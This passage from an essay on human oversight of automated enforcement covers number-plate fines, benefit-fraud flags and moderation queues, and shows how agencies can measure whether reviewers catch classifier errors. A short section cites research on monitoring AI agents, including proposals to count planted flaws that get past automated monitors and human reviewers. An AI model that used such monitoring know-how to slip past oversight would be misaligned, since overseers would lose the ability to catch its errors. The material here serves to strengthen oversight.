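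Some of these claims would be easy to bring. If the employer's letter is in the file and the decision doesn't mention it, the claimant can argue that the officer overlooked relevant evidence. The claimant does not have to prove whether the cause was trust in the software, tiredness or pressure to meet a target.

A claim is much harder to prove if it depends on showing that the officer deferred to the machine. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a triage system in which every case marked high risk ends in an adverse decision. That pattern could mean that officers no longer think for themselves, or that the system is good at finding bad cases. A court would need detailed data on many decisions to tell the difference. The government may not have collected such data, and if it has, claimants may be unable to get it.

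Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion about enforcing the AI Act. A single decision will rarely prove bias, and recreating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They think expert evidence about working conditions is more practical. An expert could examine, for instance, the warnings on the screen or when a reviewer opened and closed each file. If an officer confirmed forty fraud findings in twenty seconds each, and each file had twelve pages, she cannot have read the files. Twenty seconds would be enough, however, to review a photograph of an empty passenger seat.

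It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider tells employers that its system is fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75 per cent of the rate for men. The person overseeing it might still consider the selection fair, and the provider's figure would not bind a court applying discrimination law. Without an agreed answer, nobody can be certain that following the software was a mistake.

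Some enforcement decisions depend on a question of fact, such as whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone, so a court can establish that the reviewer was wrong. Others depend on judgement, such as whether a claimant intended to deceive or whether a joke about curtains attacks a group of people. It is hardest to prove that a reviewer deferred to the classifier in these cases, but they are also where the law has most reason to require a person's own judgement.

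### When a person makes the decision worse

A sanction can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Green objects that oversight policies assume people can correct software when they often can't, and the same objection applies to legal tests. A court concluded from the fourth Uber driver's interview that a human was involved, but the interview does not show that closing his account was right.

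Zerilli and colleagues recommend effectively barring staff from interfering with a system's output where the system performs substantially better than people at the task. Suppose software misreads 20 of 10,000 number plates. Reviewers who can retype the plates correct 15 of these, but they are working fast and introduce 30 new mistakes. The number of wrong plates rises from 20 to 35, even though a human has approved every one.

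This advice seems to conflict with the legal principle that officials must not surrender their judgement to a machine. Much of the conflict disappears if the agency divides the task, as Zerilli and colleagues also recommend. Software can read the plate while a person judges whether the driver was unloading a van. The agency can also let the reviewer reject a doubtful plate but not retype it. Her mistakes will then let some drivers off, but they won't cause a stranger to be fined.

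For a few simple sanctions, an openly automated decision may be fairer than one with a nominal reviewer. Article 22 allows this if a law authorises it and protects the people affected. A driver who knows that no human has seen her case can ask for someone to look at it, whereas if she is told that "an officer reviewed your file", she may think an appeal is pointless. But the appeal has to be easy and should suspend the penalty, because otherwise the agency transfers the work of checking to the people it has accused. Automation might suit a fine for an unpaid toll, if the only question is whether a payment arrived, but it would not suit a finding of fraud, since a payment record cannot show what somebody intended.

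## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A court can establish that a person took part in a decision without learning how many wrong flags that person fails to catch. An agency can measure this, but it needs flags that it already knows to be right or wrong.

### Four outcomes to record

A flag is either right or wrong, and a reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so each reviewed flag has one of four outcomes. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 flags.

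| | Reviewer rejects the flag | Reviewer accepts the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is wrong | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Flag is right | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Reviewers caught 240 of the 1,000 wrong flags, a catch rate of 24 per cent. Of their 300 overrides, 240 were correct, or 80 per cent. Of the 9,700 flags they upheld, 760 were wrong, or 7.8 per cent.

Without reviewers, 10 per cent of the sanctions would have been wrong, so the check removed less than a quarter of the errors. The share of wrong sanctions is low mostly because the classifier is usually right. A manager who sees only the 80 per cent may wrongly conclude that the check works well.

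The catch rate can also mislead. Reviewers who reject every flag catch every error. Rejecting 24 per cent of flags at random would give the same 24 per cent catch rate as these reviewers achieved, but would let 2,160 offenders go instead of 60. The agency therefore also needs to report how often reviewers reject correct flags, which here is 60 out of 9,000, or 0.7 per cent.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar record for people who check figures that software reads from invoices and bank statements. The record has a separate entry for unclear cases that the reviewer passes to somebody else, much like "can't tell" on the redesigned phone screen. Answering "can't tell" may spare an innocent driver a fine, but it doesn't mean that the reviewer recognised the wallet.

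### What an override rate can reveal

Most agencies know their override rate, the share of all flags that reviewers reject. Reviewers can't catch more wrong flags than they reject, so it sets an upper limit:

catch rate ≤ override rate / share of flags that are wrong

If 10 per cent of flags are wrong and reviewers override 0.5 per cent of all flags, they catch at most 5 per cent of the errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate when people oversee AI in software security, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. To make this comparison, the agency has to know how many flags are wrong.

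A high override rate is harder to interpret. Reviewers who override 30 per cent of flags may be correcting a classifier that is wrong that often. Or the classifier may be wrong only 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewers may be rejecting flags carelessly to clear the queue. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

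Even reviewers who reject most flags can let too many errors through. In the first section's Queensland example, if 2.6 million of the 2.7 million assessments showed no provable offence and the contractor's staff wrongly passed on 37,000 of those, they would have caught 98.6 per cent of the wrong flags. But 27 per cent of the 137,000 cases they sent to the revenue office would still be wrong.

### Finding out which flags were wrong

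**Seeded cases** have a known answer, and the operator places them in the review queue. Reviewers know that the queue contains such cases but not which ones, and the system cancels each one before it can lead to a sanction. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge scientific work, describes a procedure that a benefit agency could use. Staff establish the answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce one known error. For example, they could take a file in which an employer has confirmed that the wages stopped before the benefits began, and spread those wages over the whole quarter, as Michigan's agency did. A reviewer who reads the payslips can find the error.

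The same procedure compares reviewers who get no warning with reviewers who are warned to look for errors. If reviewers find the altered wages only after a warning, they have the evidence but don't normally look at it. If they miss the altered wages even after a warning, the screen may not show the payslips, or the reviewers may not understand them. The queue also needs some seeded flags that are correct, because otherwise reviewers who reject everything would score well.

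Errors seeded to test reviewers may be easier to spot than the software's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the same reviewer misses. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of the software's wrong flags but 20 per cent of seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test makes them look much better than they are. This could happen if the seeded pictures show bananas while the software's real mistakes involve wallets.

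**Blind second review** tests reviewers on real flags. Another reviewer judges a sample without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include accepted and rejected flags, and the agency has to weight the results to reflect how much of each group was rechecked. From the 10,000 flags above, an auditor might recheck 100 of the 300 rejections and 200 of the 9,700 acceptances, and find 80 wrong flags among the rejections and 16 among the acceptances. The unweighted counts give a catch rate of 80/96, or 83 per cent. But each rechecked rejection represents 3 flags and each rechecked acceptance represents 48.5, so the weighted estimate is 240 wrong flags caught and 776 missed, a catch rate of 24 per cent.

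*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses this kind of weighting in a study of clinical AI. Physicians rate a sample of cases without knowing which system produced them, and senior reviewers recheck a random tenth of the items that would not otherwise reach them.

Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, as with the wallets photographed at an angle, and so can AI systems. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight versions of an AI set-up sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label.

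**On-site checks** avoid this problem because they bring in new evidence. A parking authority could send an officer to a random sample of cars as soon as a remote reviewer confirms each fine, without telling the officer what the reviewer decided. If about 15 per cent of fines are wrong, as the Dutch data protection authority estimates, 200 visits would measure that share to within 5 percentage points. At ten minutes each, they would take about 33 hours. To calculate a catch rate, the officer would also have to visit some cars the reviewer had cleared.

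**Following up with people who did not appeal** is the slowest method, but it may be the only way to find evidence that never reached the file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will harm them, so counting appeals is not enough. The agency should contact a random sample, promise that a reply can't make the penalty worse, and check what people send.

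This test can become useless if many people don't reply. Suppose the agency writes to 300 people, 120 reply, and 30 of those prove that their sanction was wrong. The true share of wrong sanctions among the 300 could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply was guilty, to 70 per cent, if none of them was. Phoning the people who didn't reply would narrow that range more than writing to another 300.

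### How many test cases are enough

The number of seeded wrong flags depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error m at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected catch rate. An agency with no estimate can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. It then needs about 385 seeded wrong flags for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, or about 100 for a margin of 10. Finding 385 wrong flags in the ordinary queue would take far more work. If 10 per cent of flags are wrong, someone would have to determine whether each of about 3,850 flags was correct.

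These numbers are for a whole team. If one reviewer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the margin of error on that catch rate is about 22 points either way, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers protect some groups of claimants less than others should also plan for more cases, several hundred per group. With only 100 seeded cases per group, a difference between catch rates of 50 and 60 per cent could be due to chance.

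The cases also have to differ from one another. Lonkar notes that pages from a single document are not necessarily independent observations. Similarly, testers would learn little about sunglasses cases from 385 pictures of the same three wallets. Lonkar also shows that some risk remains possible even when a test finds no errors. If reviewers catch all 100 seeded flags, they could still be missing up to about 3 per cent of such errors.

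### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, airport baggage screeners have missed as many as 95 per cent of targets, though rarity may not be the only reason.

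*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they did not become measurably worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

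Confirming a flag differs from searching a suitcase because the reviewer usually knows where to look. Comparing faces is closer to enforcement review. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which the tendency to miss rare cases appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. If this tendency carries over to enforcement, reviewers will accept too many wrong flags where the classifier is usually right. Where nearly all flags are wrong, as in Queensland, real offences are rare, and reviewers may reject flags too readily.

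The share of wrong flags in a test should therefore be close to the share in the real queue. If 1 per cent of 10,000 monthly flags are wrong, adding 385 seeded errors in one month raises the share to 4.7 per cent, and reviewers will probably catch a larger proportion of errors than usual. Spreading the same 385 over a year raises the share to only 1.3 per cent.

Airports have used seeded cases for years. In many countries, a system called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that did not.

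Becker and colleagues' experiments show that seeding can also distort the measurement. In the last one, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Of the extra test images, 80 per cent contained one of the two letters and 20 per cent the other. With these images added, students found the letter used in most of them 79 per cent of the time, up from about 71 per cent. For the other letter, the rate rose from 67 to 70 per cent, which could be chance. An agency that seeds only wallets may therefore make its reviewers better at recognising wallets, and then report a catch rate that doesn't apply to anything else.

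Seeding test cases isn't always the best way to improve detection either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image. In an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce the effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms.

In 2026, Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people got feedback after every answer, while Becker and colleagues recommended giving feedback. The two papers seem to disagree because people learn different things from different kinds of feedback. Feedback on every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on a missed test image reminds people that there sometimes is. An enforcement agency should therefore tell reviewers about the seeded errors they missed, but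 not tell them they were right after every routine confirmation.

### Testing what the system did not flag

None of these tests detects omission errors if the queue contains only flagged cases. An operator sees an error only in cases that somebody audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a mathematical method for auditing as few decisions as possible while keeping the long-run share of uncorrected errors below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds even if the errors change in response to earlier audits, which is useful against fraudsters who adapt.

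A simple random sample is often too small to find rare offences. In the benefits example, 94,150 unflagged claims included 100 fraudulent ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about one fraudulent claim on average, and would have a 35 per cent chance of containing none. The agency could sample more heavily just below the threshold and among claims that drew a complaint, as long as every other claim still had some chance of selection. It would then weight the results as in the blind review.

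Ordinary checks that ignore the score serve the same purpose. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of American food aid. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flags alone, and 25 reached it by also keeping ordinary reviews. The simulation uses an assumed rate, not a measured one, for how often reviewers correct a flagged error.

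For platforms, the equivalent is the sample of closed reports described earlier. Only 10 of the 500 reports in that example were valid, so the estimate of 1,400 wrongly closed reports a day is rough, and the true number could plausibly be from 750 to 2,550. The platform can test whether a moderator would recognise these threats by putting some of them in the ordinary queue without showing how the software scored them.

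A school can test its gun detector by having someone carry a replica past the cameras when the building is empty. It should agree on the time with the police first, and keep the alert in a test channel that can't dispatch anyone.

### What has been tried on real reviewers

Proposals for measuring oversight are more common than measurements. Ghanem proposes tracking the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch over time, testing how well reviewers do without the machine, and comparing review time with the time available, but he reports no new experiment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers, and that the delay between an AI agent's action and the human correction be measured. Both measures would suit a platform, where a threat has to get past the classifier and then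 the moderator.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a seeded test on an AI reviewer, planting wrong figures in drafts and telling the reviewer how common errors were. The reviewer checked more lines when errors were more common. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so its misses came from not looking up such a line. People may behave differently, since some of the pathologists described earlier gave up their own correct answers.

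Oversight research in general mostly studies people on artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework, notes that independent evaluations have mostly taken place under simulated conditions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for checking AI agents' work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

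Threat Image Projection is the main exception, because it tests screeners on the job. However, it measures whether they find a hidden threat, not whether they reject a false alarm from the machine.

London's Metropolitan Police publishes figures that come close to a catch rate. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force's live face recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, eight of them about Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. They spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none of them, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

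If officers left four of the ten people wrongly flagged alone because they saw that the faces didn't match, they caught 40 per cent of the wrong alerts before a stop and all of them before an arrest. Ten cases are too few to establish either rate. The share caught before a stop could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent, and even if one wrong alert in four led to an arrest, a sample of ten could include no arrests.

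The same difficulty is clearer in a smaller trial, in which the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The false positive rate was tiny even though the only alert was wrong, and one case is too few to usefully estimate how often reviewers catch the system's errors.

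Queensland's published counts don't show what share of the system's errors reviewers catch. The Queensland Audit Office concluded in September 2025 that the transport department still needed to assess how complete and effective its controls were, including human review.

### When to suspend the system

Before seeing any test results, the operator should write down which ones would lead it to suspend the system, because an agency that depends on a system will find reasons to accept a bad score. The rules are unlikely to set these limits for it. Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and acceptable limits to the organisations.

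| Test result | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| Too many confirmed sanctions are wrong (over 17 per cent for the repayment demand with penalty in the benefits example) | The sanction, while reviewers keep reading flags |
| Reviewers reject wrong flags no more often than right ones | Every sanction that depends on their approval |
| Reviewers miss nearly all errors of one kind, or against one group | Sanctions in those cases |
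| Closed reports include serious threats | Automatic closure, while the classifier keeps flagging posts |
| The operator cannot establish the truth about a sample of cases | New sanctions, until it can |

The agency can act on a very bad result before it has the full sample. If reviewers catch 5 of the first 50 seeded errors, the true catch rate is almost certainly below 25 per cent, and waiting for the other 335 cases would only add wrong sanctions. A borderline result needs more cases. If 40 of 200 confirmed penalties turn out to be wrong, the true share could be as low as 14 or 15 per cent, which is within the limit. Because an honest claimant loses much more from a wrong penalty than the agency loses from a late one, the agency could hold new penalties while it checks another few hundred.

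Someone also needs the power to act on the test results. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the person assessing an applicant may ignore the AI's evaluation, while the staff who oversee the whole system may switch it off. An enforcement agency should give the power to switch the system off to a named official whose budget and targets don't depend on the number of fines. Ghanem suggests practising the shutdown and recording how long it takes.

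Stopping new sanctions doesn't help people who have already received one. If reviewers passed a test in January and failed the next one in June, the agency doesn't know when they began to miss errors. It should recheck the sanctions issued between the two tests, starting with penalties people are still paying.
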